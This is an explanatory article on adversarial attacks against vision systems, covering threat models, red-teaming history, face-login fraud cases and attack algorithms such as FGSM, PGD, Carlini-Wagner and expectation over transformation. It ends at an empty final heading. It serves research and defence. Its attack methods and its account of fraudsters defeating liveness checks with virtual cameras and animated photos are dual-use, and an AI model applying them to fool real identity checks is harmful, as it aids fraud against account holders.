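# Attacking vision systems to find their weaknesses before defences are built

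## What it means to attack a vision system in order to protect it

A vision system is software that turns camera images or other optical input into labels, object positions, distances or decisions. Cars use it to find pedestrians and traffic lights, and hospitals use it to help read X-rays. Researchers have known since 2013 that changes to an image too small for a person to notice can make the software give a wrong answer. A large research field has grown around this weakness. Researchers attack vision systems to learn how they fail, and use the same attacks to build defences and test them.

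### From pixels to a label

A computer stores a picture as a grid of numbers. A colour image has a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, so an image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, contains 150,528 numbers. From these numbers, an image classifier computes one raw score, or logit, for each class. The softmax formula turns the logits into probabilities: pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), where zᵢ is the logit of class i. The probabilities add up to 1, and the class with the largest probability becomes the label.

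The standard illustration is a photograph of a panda. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave it to GoogLeNet, a network that sorts photographs into the classes of a large collection called ImageNet. They then shifted the input values up or down by .007 on the network's own scale, about the smallest step an ordinary 8-bit image can hold, choosing each direction to increase the network's error. The changed photograph looks the same to a person, but the network's answer went from "panda" at 57.7% to "gibbon" at 99.3%. *Convolutional neural networks*, an overview for radiologists, reprints both pictures with these scores.

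The logits make the swing easier to judge. At 57.7% confidence, the panda logit was only 0.31 above the pooled score of all the other classes (the logarithm of the sum of their exponentials). At 99.3%, the gibbon logit was 4.95 above the pooled score of the others. The network was not very sure of the panda before the attack, but attacks can also work on confident classifications. *Beyond Vulnerabilities*, a survey of the field by Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), shows a robin that another network, VGG-19, classified correctly with 98.23% confidence. A change of at most 4/255 per pixel was enough to produce a wrong label.

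Many vision systems output more than a single label, so they can fail in more ways. An object detector draws a box around each object it finds and labels it. Under attack, it may miss an object, draw its box in the wrong place, or report an object that isn't there. A segmentation model assigns a class to every pixel, so an attack can shift the outline of a road or a tumour.

### The terms of an attack

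The altered panda is an adversarial example, an input deliberately changed to make a model get it wrong. The difference between the altered image and the original image x is the perturbation, usually written δ, so the adversarial example is x + δ. In the common formulation, the attacker looks for the δ that does the most damage to the output while keeping the perturbation's size, ‖δ‖, at or below a limit ε.

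Researchers measure the size of a perturbation with several different norms. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes, and the ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If each of the 150,528 values in a picture changes by .007, the perturbation measures .007 in ℓ∞, about 2.7 in ℓ2 and about 1,054 in ℓ1. A claim that a model withstands perturbations "up to size ε" therefore can't be interpreted without knowing the norm.

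Limiting how much an attacker can change an image more or less guarantees that its true label stays the same, without anyone having to check each picture. Without a limit, the attacker could paint a gibbon over the panda, and "gibbon" would be the right answer. But the limit is a convenience for laboratory research. Goodfellow's definition, which *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) quotes, covers any input "intentionally designed to cause the model to make a mistake". That includes a sticker put on a road sign to fool a model, even if every driver can see it.

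Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's architecture and weights, and can calculate how every logit responds to a small change in every pixel. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send in images and read the outputs, or prepare the attack on a substitute model and hope that it also works on the target. Guo and colleagues place grey-box attacks, in which the attacker has partial knowledge, between the two. Biggio and Roli (2017) point out in *Wild Patterns* that even a black-box attacker knows something about the model, for example that an animal classifier takes pixels as input and was trained on pictures of animals.

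The last distinction is between untargeted and targeted attacks. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model makes any mistake, such as reading a stop sign as anything else. A targeted attack has to produce a specific mistake, such as making the model read the stop sign as a speed-limit sign. Targeted attacks are harder, but usually more useful to an attacker with a particular goal.

### Red teams

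The practice of appointing people to play the enemy comes from wargaming and is older than any of this software. The red team played the enemy and the blue team played the home side, according to StrategyPage's *Murphy's Law* (2015). In American simulations of the early 1960s, some run by the RAND Corporation, a think tank, the red team represented the Soviet Union.

Computer security borrowed the terms *red team*, for attackers, and *blue team*, for defenders. The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, defines a red team as a group "authorized and organized to emulate a potential adversary's attack" on an enterprise. Its job is to improve security by showing the blue team what a successful attack does and what works against it. NIST's *Red Team Blue Team Approach* adds that the blue team typically has to defend the enterprise over a significant period and in realistic operating conditions.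 The University at Albany (2019) defines red teaming more loosely, as any simulation of an adversary whose results are measured and used to improve defences.

Most research on vision systems fits Albany's definition but not NIST's. A doctoral student who attacks a downloaded classifier is simulating an adversary, but no enterprise or blue team is involved.

In machine learning, the method began with spam filters. Biggio and Roli trace the first work to 2004, when researchers showed that changing a few well-chosen words in an email could get it past a linear filter, which adds up weighted evidence, while keeping the message readable. Spammers were discovering this by trial and error. From 2005 they put their text inside images, where word filters could not read it. Filter designers responded with software that extracts text from images, and spammers then added random noise to the images. Biggio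 and Roli call this a reactive arms race, in which each side waits for the other's move, and object that it leaves the designer exposed to every attack that has not happened yet. They propose that the designer act as both attacker and defender before releasing the system.

AI adopted the name "red teaming" much later than the practice. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, describe AI red teaming as a recent field that has developed largely separately from the older one in cybersecurity. They draw on a review of 99 papers on AI red teams and 69 on cyber red teams. Attacks on AI components appeared in all of the AI papers and none of the cyber papers. They also criticise AI red teams for tending to test the model and neglect the system around it.

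### The discovery of 2013

Two 2013 papers turned scattered worries about learning software into a method. The first was *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, by Biggio, Corona and colleagues (open copy 2017). They trained a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes with a boundary, on 100 images of handwritten digits. They then altered a correctly classified 3 step by step, each time in the direction that most quickly lowered its score as a 3. They limited the total change to 5,000 grey levels across 784 pixels, an average of about 6 levels out of 255 per pixel. The altered image only weakly resembled a 7, but the classifier reliably labelled it as one.

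Biggio and colleagues' more practical target was software that detects malicious PDF files. Adding 5 to 10 keywords to a file was almost always enough to get it past a linear detector. The search for such changes at first worked much less well against neural networks, because their scores were nearly flat around many of the malicious files and gave it no slope to follow. Adding a term that drew the search towards the features of ordinary files got it past the networks as well, which showed that they had looked tougher only because the search was weak.

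In December of that year, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reported the same kind of failure in the deep networks that had recently come to dominate image recognition. For a given image, they chose a wrong label and looked for the smallest perturbation, measured by the ℓ2 norm, that would make the network assign that label. They succeeded with every image they tried and called the results "adversarial examples". In one figure, AlexNet, a leading network of the time, labels every altered photograph an ostrich.

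Szegedy and colleagues used handwritten digits to test whether these networks were merely sensitive to noise. The networks still classified 51% of the digits correctly under random noise so heavy that a person could hardly read them, but none under adversarial perturbations with roughly a sixteenth of the noise's spread. The direction of the change caused the errors, and random sampling almost never finds such a direction.

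The other surprise was that an adversarial example made for one network often fooled another with a different design or different training pictures. In tests on digits, the share that did so ranged from 2% to 87%, depending on the pair of models. Even so, keeping a model's weights secret would not be enough to keep attackers out.

Many later papers date the whole field from this work. Biggio and Roli regard that as a mistake which led newcomers to rediscover what security researchers already knew, and the spam papers of 2004 support their view. The 2013 results added photo classifiers, which nobody had thought of as targets, to the systems known to be at risk.

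### The case for attacking first

Goodfellow and colleagues called knowledge of the flaw "an opportunity to fix it". Tianfu Wu, an engineering professor at North Carolina State University, made a stronger claim in 2025, when his group released RisingAttacK, an attack on image classifiers. He says in NC State's *New Attack Can Make AI ‘See’ Whatever You Want* that "you must identify a vulnerability in order to defend against it". NC State's *Rising to a New Challenge* compares the work to that of "white hats", hackers whom companies hire to break into their own systems.

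Wu's sentence is hard to dispute when applied to repairs, since nobody can fix a particular fault that nobody has found, but it is too strong as a claim about defence in general. Some defences can be built without first finding an attack. An engineer can limit what a car does in response to a single camera reading without knowing how the reading might go wrong, and for some models a mathematician can prove that no perturbation below a certain size will change the output.

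Finding a vulnerability is not enough to protect a system. In 2025, Sinha and colleagues listed adversarial examples on image classifiers among the flaws with no known fix, after more than a decade of study had brought little progress on robustness. Knowing about a flaw helps attackers as well as defenders. In NC State's *AI Networks Are More Vulnerable to Malicious Attacks Than Previously Thought*, Wu warns that an attacker who knows of a vulnerability could use it to cause an accident.

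Biggio and colleagues argued in 2013 that the designer should find a system's weakness before an adversary exploits it, measure how much harm the attack does, and devise a countermeasure if the harm is serious. Some attacks will turn out to be too feeble or too impractical to justify a defence, but the designer has to try an attack to find out.

Researchers attack models for two reasons, and the same result can mean different things depending on the reason. Some attack an undefended model to learn how it fails, and they learn something as soon as an attack succeeds. Others attack a defended model to find out whether the defence works. In that case a failed attack is hard to interpret, because the defence may have worked or the attack may have been too weak.

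Defensive distillation shows the danger of testing a defence only against existing attacks. It trains a second network on the probabilities that a first one outputs, and it had cut the success rate of the attacks then in use from 95% to 0.5%. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner's *Towards Evaluating the Robustness* (2016) then presented three new attacks that succeeded 100% of the time, with or without the defence. The 0.5% figure was accurate for the old attacks but was almost no guide to the network's safety.

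### The cycle of attack and defence

The work therefore runs in a cycle. Researchers first define a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and can change. Without one, nobody can judge whether an attack was fair or a defence relevant. The researchers then search for an attack within those limits. If the attack does enough damage, they build a defence. They or, better, somebody else then attack the defence with full knowledge of how it works, which is called an adaptive attack. If the defence breaks, its designers revise it. Biggio and Roli want all of this to happen before anyone deploys the system.

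The last step is to test the attack on real equipment. Until then the attacker has been editing numbers inside a computer, but a person who wants to fool a car has to change the road sign or the light that reaches the lens. Distance, glare and the camera itself may spoil a delicate pattern. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) was an early study of this problem. An attack can need little equipment. In a demonstration that OpenAI describes, someone printed an altered picture of a washing machine on ordinary paper and photographed the sheet with a smartphone, and the classifier labelled the photograph a safe.

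## Deciding what the attacker wants, knows and can change

Suppose a laboratory claims that its classifier withstands every perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of 1.5 or less, and another group then fools it with perturbations whose ℓ∞ norm stays below 0.1. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) use similar figures in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* to argue that the second group has learned something useful but hasn't broken the defence, because the laboratory never claimed to resist such changes. On a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, changing every value by 0.1 gives an ℓ2 norm of nearly 39, about 26 times the laboratory's limit.

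If a claim that a classifier is "robust" doesn't specify which changes to the image count, either no experiment can refute it or a trivial one can, such as painting over the picture. Carlini and colleagues therefore treat the threat model as part of the defence. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a voluntary guide also called AI 100-2, defines NIST's current terms for the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities.

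### Goals

Vassilev and colleagues name three goals an attacker may have. In an availability breakdown, the attacker stops other people from using the system, for example by sending it images that take unusually long to process. In a privacy compromise, the attacker extracts information about the model or its training data, such as whether a certain person's photograph was in the training set. In an integrity violation, the attacker makes the system give wrong answers. The guide calls using adversarial examples to do this "evasion".

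"Wrong answers" is still too vague a goal for a test. A face-recognition login can fail by letting a stranger in or by keeping the account's owner out, and a thief wants only the first. The thief may need to pass as one particular customer or, more easily, as any customer. If a tester counts every error as a success for the attacker, the resulting success rate doesn't measure any of these cases.

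### Knowledge

In their NIST report, Vassilev and colleagues define a white-box attacker as one who knows the model's architecture, weights, training data and training settings. They admit that this is a very strong assumption but justify it as a test against the worst case. They call black-box attacks the most practical because the attacker uses only the interface that ordinary users have. Grey-box attackers may know the architecture but not the weights, or the weights but not the training data.

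Some black-box attackers can see the model's scores, while others see only its final decision. Scores make the search for a successful attack easier because they show whether a small change has helped, even when the decision stays the same.

### Permitted changes

The NIST guide lists six attacker capabilities: control of the training data, control of the model, control of the source code, control of the inputs at the time of use, the ability to send queries, and a "label limit", which covers whether the attacker can also choose the labels of training examples. Attacks on a finished vision system mostly need control of the inputs, the ability to send queries, or both. The guide leaves attacks on the platform around the model, such as the phone or server it runs on, to traditional cybersecurity.

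Control of the inputs can still mean many things. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, separate five cases:

- **Indistinguishable perturbation.** The attacker receives an image and may change it only in ways that a person can't detect.
- **Content-preserving perturbation.** The attacker may change the image visibly as long as the content survives. Someone who streams a pay-per-view boxing match illegally can crop the video to get past a copyright filter, and the viewers won't mind.
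- **Non-suspicious input.** The attacker may present anything that looks ordinary to a human observer, such as a disguise that gets a banned person past both the cameras and the guards.
- **Content-constrained input.** The attacker may build any input that carries a certain message or function. A spammer can design a picture from scratch, but it has to contain the advertisement.
- **Unconstrained input.** The attacker may present anything at all, like a thief alone with a stolen phone that unlocks by face.

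In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product whose attackers would have to stay within the first case, and couldn't find a convincing one. They also found that well over fifty recent papers on defences used a rule that fits the first case best.

### The 8/255 rule

The most familiar version of this rule allows no pixel value to change by more than 8/255. An ordinary 8-bit image stores each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the attacker may raise or lower each one by at most 8, about 3% of the range. In norm notation, the rule is ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 8/255.

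The rule's appeal is practical. It fits in one line, a program can enforce it by trimming any larger change, and two laboratories that apply it to the same test images can compare their results. It also gives robustness an exact meaning. For a model f and an image x with true label y, the attacker's best result is

max L(f(x + δ), y) over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 8/255,

where L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The average of this maximum over many images is one of the standard measures that Carlini and colleagues give. It is exact only on paper. With 17 possible settings for each of 150,528 values, the rule permits more than 10^185,000 versions of a single picture, so a tester has to search for a bad one and can't be sure of having found the worst.

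This enormous set still leaves out some ordinary pictures. Gilmer and colleagues point out that a person would barely notice if the whole image moved sideways by one pixel, yet the shift counts as a large perturbation in any of the usual norms. Where a black edge meets a white background, a value can change by 255 levels, almost 32 times the limit. A slight rotation has the same effect. A sticker exceeds the limit because it changes a few pixels a great deal. A change of lighting can exceed it across nearly the whole image. If the sun comes out and raises every value by a tenth of the range, each moves about 25 levels. If the attacker replaces the image altogether, there is no original from which to measure a perturbation.

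The limit of 8 is a convention, and raising it wouldn't help much. A higher limit would allow the brighter picture, but also heavy noise that anyone can see. The norms are a poor guide to what people notice. Gilmer and colleagues reprint a set of pictures that are all the same ℓ2 distance from an original, although some look almost identical to it and others look badly damaged.

### One face login, three attackers

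A bank might let customers log in to its app by looking at their phone. A neural network turns a picture of the face into a list of numbers, and the bank compares this list with the one it stored when the customer signed up. If the two lists are close enough, the app logs the person in. The app also asks the person to blink or turn their head, a "liveness check" meant to rule out a printed photograph. In each of the following cases, the attacker wants to get into one particular customer's account.

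**An attacker with the weights** can calculate how changing each pixel moves the list of numbers towards the customer's. Vassilev and colleagues describe an early attack of this type, in which researchers printed patterned eyeglass frames that made face-recognition software miss the wearer or take them for somebody else. A tester who plays this attacker learns how small a change makes the network mistake one person for another, and which parts of the face affect its output most. The repair would be a change to the network, such as retraining it.

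**An attacker who can only submit photos** has to experiment. If the app reports how close the match was, the attacker can alter a photo slightly, keep the changes that raise the score and repeat. If the app only accepts or rejects the photo, the search is harder but still possible. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box attacks typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. The tester therefore has reason to check whether the app reveals its scores and how many failed attempts it allows before locking the account. The bank can fix both without changing the network.

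Limits on queries don't stop every attacker, because an attacker can do most of the work without querying the target. *ATLAS* (2020), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems that the American research non-profit MITRE still updates, includes a red-team exercise against a commercial face-identification service. The team trained a substitute model on public data, used it to design a pattern, and fooled the real service with a printed copy.

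**An attacker who replaces the camera feed** makes a video of the real customer from a photograph and gives it to the app as if it came from the camera. The network then correctly recognises the customer. The weakness is that the bank trusts the pictures to come from a live camera on an unmodified phone. Even a network that perfectly passed a test under the 8/255 rule would let this attacker in.

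### A tax fraud in Shanghai

Criminals have carried out this third attack. According to MITRE, they bought identity details and high-definition photographs of faces on an online black market and registered accounts with a Chinese tax system in the victims' names. They bought cheap customised phones and obtained modified versions of Android and a virtual camera app, which feeds other apps a prepared video instead of the camera's picture. They used another program to animate the photographs, and the tax system accepted the resulting videos as the victims. The group then used the accounts to send invoices to supposed clients.

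The South China Morning Post's *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters* adds that the faces in the videos nodded, blinked and opened their mouths. It also reports that Shanghai prosecutors had charged two people, who had been operating since 2018, and valued the fake invoices at 500 million yuan (US$76.2 million). *Camera Hijack Attack on Facial Recognition System* (2023), in AVID's public database of AI failures, describes the pair as "collecting" $77 million, but the value printed on false invoices isn't the same as money received.

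MITRE classes the break-in as evasion of an AI model, which is only partly right because the face in the video was the victim's and only the liveness check failed. The attack falls on both sides of NIST's boundary, since the fake video is an input that fools a model, while the tampered phone is a matter for traditional cybersecurity. A team that tests only the model would miss the phone tampering.

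The method has since become easier. Mitchell's *MITRE flags deepfake KYC threat using face-swap tools* (2025) describes a newer entry in the catalogue, from the red team of iProov, a biometrics company. The team used widely available face-swapping tools and a virtual camera to pass liveness checks in a test environment and complete an identity check under a false name. iProov has a commercial interest in such threats, but there have also been criminal convictions for face-swapping attacks. OECD's *AI Face-Swapping Used to Bypass Facial Recognition and Commit Financial Fraud* (2025), a machine-written summary, reports that a man in Nanjing used face-swapping software to get into 23 people's accounts on a financial platform, stole 15,996 yuan and was sentenced to four and a half years in prison.

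### The objection that laboratory attackers are unrealistic

None of these criminals seems to have needed a carefully calculated perturbation, which is roughly what critics of the research had said. Gilmer and colleagues argue that papers on defences mostly study "toy games" that match no particular security concern. Their best-known example is the stop sign. In many papers, an attacker makes tiny changes to a sign so that self-driving cars misread it. That takes effort and expertise, and it may not work on the car's actual software. An attacker could instead put a bag over the sign or knock it over, which works against any model in any light. Signs also blow over in the wind, so a car's designers have to plan for missing signs anyway. Similarly, an intruder facing both a guard and a camera would prefer a good prosthetic disguise, which fools both, to odd glasses that fool only the camera.

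In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) present three case studies. (Gradients are the pixel-by-pixel slopes that a white-box attacker follows.) One of the studies, which Vassilev and colleagues summarise, examined a commercial detector that uses images of web pages to spot phishing pages, which are fakes made to steal passwords. From 4,600 pages that the detector had marked as uncertain, Apruzzese's team picked out 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had used simple tricks such as cropping, masking and blurring, and none had used optimisation.

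This is good evidence about what ordinary phishers do, but the sample contained only pages that the detector couldn't classify with confidence. A well-calculated attack would aim to have its page confidently classified as harmless, and such a page would not have been in the sample. The study shows that plenty of attackers succeed without computing gradients, but it can't rule out that others do compute them.

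Fraud against identity checks looks much the same. Vassilev and colleagues report that ID.me, a company that verifies identities for American state agencies, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face check in the second half of 2020. People wore masks, used deepfakes or held up pictures of somebody else. In another case, a New Jersey man used wigs in an unemployment-benefit fraud worth $2.5 million. The guide lists this as evasion of face recognition, but MITRE's account suggests that forged driving licences fooled the system. He put photographs of himself in wigs on the licences and then submitted selfies to match, so the software correctly matched two pictures of the same man.

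*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) takes the objection further for software that detects network intrusions. It argues that most defences against gradient attacks in that field have large drawbacks and little benefit. An intruder there can't see the model's gradients and usually can't query the model. The argument is weaker for a face login, because it has to respond to anyone who holds up a phone.

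### The reply: worst cases and poor secrets

The two sides are closer than this suggests. Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of the panda paper, co-wrote both the critique by Gilmer and colleagues and, seven months later, the paper by Carlini and colleagues, which defends research on small perturbations. Carlini and colleagues concede that the usual norm limits match real threats poorly, and that a model which withstands small perturbations may still fail in realistic conditions. But they think a model that can't withstand even small perturbations will "almost certainly" fail in those conditions too.

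Their main argument concerns rare failures. Suppose a system fails once in a billion random cases. A tester who tries a million random cases has just under a 0.1% chance of seeing a failure, so the system will almost certainly look the same as one that never fails. If a strong attacker searches directly for a failure and can't find one, that is much better evidence that the system is safe, from accidents as well as attacks, than a million random trials without a failure. This partly answers the stop-sign objection, since a car's maker has reason to look for rare errors whether or not anyone plans to cause them.

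Testing against a strong attacker may also cover a cruder one. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) reasonably assumes that an attacker without gradients would follow much the same strategy, trying random changes and keeping the best. This applies only to attackers who search for a perturbation, and the worst case in a laboratory test is the worst only among the changes the test permits. An attacker with the weights and a limit of 8/255 knows everything about the network but can change the picture only slightly. The Shanghai group controlled the whole picture and, as far as MITRE's account goes, knew nothing about the network. Neither attacker is stronger overall, so a bank that has tested against one has learned very little about the other.

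If the bank keeps its network's weights secret, it may still face an attacker who has them. Carlini and colleagues advise against relying on such secrecy, citing Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from 1883 that a security system should stay safe even if the enemy knows how it works. Cryptographers keep keys secret, but a sound secret has to be easy to replace after a leak and impossible to work out by querying the system. Weights do badly on both counts, because replacing them means retraining the network and an attacker can use the system's answers to train a substitute. Sometimes an attacker can get the weights directly. MITRE records a project in which researchers extracted neural networks from apps they had downloaded from Google's Play store. If the bank's app runs its face recognition on the phone, every customer with the app has a copy of the weights.

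## How an attack is found

An attacker who has extracted a network's weights from a phone app uses them to find small changes to a picture that raise the loss L. The attacker treats this search as an optimisation problem because the 8/255 rule permits too many versions of the picture to try them all.

The usual loss for a classifier is the cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the true class. For the panda, with a probability of 57.7%, the loss is 0.55. If an attack pushes that probability down to 1%, the loss rises to 4.6. In a targeted attack, the attacker instead lowers −log p for the wrong class they want the model to choose.

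### One step along the slope

Goodfellow and colleagues made the panda picture with the fast gradient sign method. It starts from the gradient ∇L, the slopes of the loss for all 150,528 values in the picture. A positive slope means that raising the value raises the loss. Backpropagation, the procedure that also computes slopes when a network is trained, produces the whole list in one pass back through the network. The perturbation is then

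δ = ε · sign(∇L(f(x), y)),

where "sign" replaces each slope with +1 or −1. Every value moves by the full limit ε, upwards if its slope is positive and downwards if it is negative.

If the loss rises in a straight line, the best possible attack under an ℓ∞ limit ignores the size of the slopes and moves every value as far as allowed. Each value has its own limit, so moving one less doesn't let another move more. Under an ℓ2 limit, the values share one limit, so the attacker does better to move the values with the steepest slopes furthest.

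Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks, though not linear, are close enough to linear for the method to work, because designers build them from nearly linear parts that are easy to train. The method is exact for a linear classifier. They tested it on one that told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. With ε = 0.25, on a scale where 0 is no ink and 1 is full ink, the attack raised the error rate to 99%. To a person, the added pattern looked unrelated to 3s or 7s.

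### Why ordinary noise misses the weakness

Suppose a linear model scores a picture by multiplying each of its 150,528 values by a weight and adding the results. Every weight is +0.001 or −0.001, and the attacker may change each value by 8/255, or about 0.0314.

If the attacker follows the signs of the weights, every move pushes the score the same way, by 0.0314 × 0.001. No single move matters, but together they shift the score by

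150,528 × 0.0314 × 0.001 ≈ 4.7.

If the score is the wrong class's logit minus the right class's, a shift of 4.7 raises the wrong class's probability from 50% to about 99.1%.

Now suppose a tester chooses each direction by tossing a coin. About half of the moves push the score up, the other half push it down, and they nearly cancel. The typical total of n coin tosses, counting heads as +1 and tails as −1, is √n, which here is 388. The typical shift is therefore

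388 × 0.0314 × 0.001 ≈ 0.012,

which takes the wrong class from 50% to 50.3%. Both perturbations change every value by the same amount, so they have the same ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms. Only their directions differ, and that makes one 388 times as strong as the other.

Running the noise test many more times hardly helps. The best of a billion random patterns would shift the score by only about 0.07.

Training on random noise fails as a defence for a similar reason. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one network on digits with a random +ε or −ε added to each pixel, and another on digits with random amounts between those limits. On adversarial digits, the two networks had error rates of 86.2% and 90.4%, compared with 89.4% for the same kind of network trained without noise.

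A larger picture also lets the attacker shift the score further by adding up more small changes, unless the model's weights are smaller to compensate. A digit of 28 by 28 grey pixels has 784 values, so with the same weights the attacker could shift the score by only 0.025.

### Step, project, repeat

The slopes in a real network are correct only for the picture at which the attacker computed them. By the time every value has moved by 8 levels, some of the slopes may have changed sign. Projected gradient descent deals with this by taking small steps and computing the gradient again after each one:

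xₜ₊₁ = Proj(xₜ + α · sign(∇L(f(xₜ), y))).

Here α is the size of a step, and Proj, the projection, moves the picture back inside the permitted limit if the step has taken it outside. Under the 8/255 rule, the projection simply trims each value. If a pixel starts at level 100 and each step is 2 levels, four upward steps take it to 108. A fifth would take it to 110, so the projection puts it back at 108. If its slope then turns negative, the next step takes it down to 106. (The name says "descent" because the method descends on the negative of the loss.)

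The extra steps make a large difference. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) benchmarked more than a hundred attacks, using a ResNet-50, a common image classifier, to calculate perturbations of up to 16/255 for 1,000 pictures. The one-step method fooled that network on 49.2% of the pictures, while ten smaller steps, without a random start, fooled it on 99.6%.

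A search that follows the gradient to increase a model's loss can still stop at a local maximum when a higher one is nearby. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) tested how serious this problem is by starting the search from 100,000 random points within the limit around the same picture. They repeated this for a few handwritten digits and small photographs. The searches ended at many different perturbations, often roughly at right angles to each other, but the final losses were nearly the same, with no extreme outliers. The loss also stopped rising after a small number of steps.

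Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better than projected gradient descent. If they are right, a model that withstands it should withstand all such attacks. Their evidence comes from small images and networks with usable gradients, and they acknowledge that their searches could have missed a much higher but isolated peak in the loss.

### The smallest change that works

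Projected gradient descent looks for the most damage within a fixed limit. A tester may instead want to know how little change is enough. Carlini and Wagner turned this question into a search that now bears their names, and used it to break defensive distillation. For a target class k, the ℓ2 version minimises

‖δ‖₂² + c · g(x + δ), with g(x′) = max(0, largest other logit − zₖ).

The first term is the size of the perturbation. The second, g, is the gap between the target class's logit and the leading class's. Once the target takes the lead, g is zero and only the size is left to reduce, so the search ends just past the point where the label changes. If the attacker wants the model to make the mistake with high confidence, a small change to g makes the search continue until the target leads by a chosen margin.

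The constant c sets the balance between the two terms. If it is too small, shrinking the perturbation takes priority and the label never changes. On handwritten digits, attacks with c below 0.1 rarely succeeded. Attacks with c above 1 always succeeded but changed the picture more than necessary, because a large c gives priority to changing the label. Carlini and Wagner use binary search to find the right value, trying 20 values of c with 10,000 gradient steps for each. That makes 200,000 steps for one picture, compared with one for the fast gradient sign method.

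Pixel values have to stay between 0 and 1, so the search works on a free variable w and computes each pixel as ½(tanh(w) + 1), which can't leave that range. The finished picture must also use whole levels from 0 to 255, and these perturbations are sometimes so small that rounding spoils them. Carlini and Wagner correct this by adjusting one pixel value at a time. In an extreme case, they fooled Inception v3, another ImageNet classifier, by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, which is one level out of 255.

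An attacker can use the same method for other goals by changing the loss. Ordered top-K attacks such as RisingAttacK, for example, are designed to control the order of a model's highest-ranked labels.

### Averaging over many views

A perturbation made for one exact file may stop working when someone photographs it from a slightly different angle. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, dealt with this by including the changes of view in the search. Their method, expectation over transformation, maximises

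E[ log pₖ(v(x′)) − λ · d(v(x′), v(x)) ],

where v is a random view of the picture, such as a rotated, darkened or noisy copy, and E is the average over all such views. The probability of the target class is pₖ, d measures how different the altered and original pictures look in that view, and λ sets how heavily this difference counts. Nobody can compute the average over every possible view, so each step draws a few at random and averages their gradients:

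gradient ≈ (1/n) · [∇L(f(v₁(x′)), y) + … + ∇L(f(vₙ(x′)), y)].

A change that helps in only one view mostly averages out, and a change that helps in nearly all of them remains.

Athalye and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 ImageNet pictures, each with a random target class and 1,000 random views. On average, the classifier gave the target label to 96.4% of the views, compared with 0.01% for views of the original pictures. The team also coloured a 3D-printed turtle so that the classifier would call it a rifle. In 100 photographs from many viewpoints, the classifier called it a rifle 82 times, something else wrong 16 times and a turtle twice. A baseball coloured so that the classifier would call it an espresso succeeded in 59 of 100 photographs. Covering more kinds of view generally takes a larger and more visible perturbation.

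The same averaging works when the randomness is in the model rather than the camera. Some defences resize the picture by a random amount or switch parts of the network on and off, so two runs on the same picture give different gradients. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) explain in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the attacker can run the model several times, average the gradients and use the result in any of the searches above. An attack that uses a single run may fail only because it was fitted to one random draw and the model then makes a different one.

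### Attacking by asking questions

An attacker without the weights can't run backpropagation, but can estimate the gradient if the system returns its scores. The direct way is to change one value in the picture, see how the score changes, and do the same for every other value. For a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, this takes 150,529 queries, including one for the unaltered picture, and the attacker must repeat them after each step.

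Using random patterns takes much less work. The attacker of the linear model adds a faint random pattern to the picture, records the change in the score and repeats this with 1,000 patterns. The attacker then averages the patterns, weighting each by the change it caused. This estimate has the right sign for only about 53% of the values. But moving every value by 8/255 according to those signs shifts the score by about 0.31, which is 25 times the typical random shift and about as large as the panda's lead over all the other classes. The patterns are the same kind of noise that made such a poor test, but they are useful here because the attacker measures the effect of each one.

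*Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), the manual of a software library for testing models, describes a component that automatically replaces the true gradient with an estimate based on a chosen number of the model's predictions. This lets a tester imitate a black-box attacker without changing the attack code.

If a system reports only a label, the attacker can start with a picture that the model already gets wrong and move it towards the original in small steps, keeping only the steps that leave the label wrong. Wang and colleagues call this a decision-based attack, and they call an attack that uses the model's scores a score-based attack. Testers who have the model's weights sometimes use both kinds. Tramèr and colleagues found cases in which such an attack succeeded on a loss that was hard to differentiate.

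### Attacking a substitute

A transfer attack is an attack prepared on a substitute model. Even a rough substitute can be enough, as the linear example shows. If the substitute's weights have the same sign as the target's for only 60% of the inputs, an attack that follows those signs still shifts the target's score by about 0.94. With 51% agreement, the shift is 0.094, nearly eight times the typical random shift.

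The perturbation that works best on the substitute may transfer less well than a weaker one. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, the ten-step attack fooled the substitute, a ResNet-50, on 99.6% of the pictures, but it fooled a vision transformer, a network that processes a picture as a grid of patches, on only 7.5%. The cruder one-step attack fooled the transformer on 11.9%. The extra steps had fitted the perturbation to peculiarities of the ResNet.

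Averaging helps here too. Momentum, which carries over part of the previous steps' direction, raised the ten-step figure to 14.5%. OPS, which averages gradients over many random transformations and perturbations, reached 90.6% on the same transformer. Wang and colleagues also found that several newer methods did worse than older ones that their designers hadn't compared them with, so a recent transfer attack isn't necessarily a strong test of a defence.

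### A transfer attack on current models

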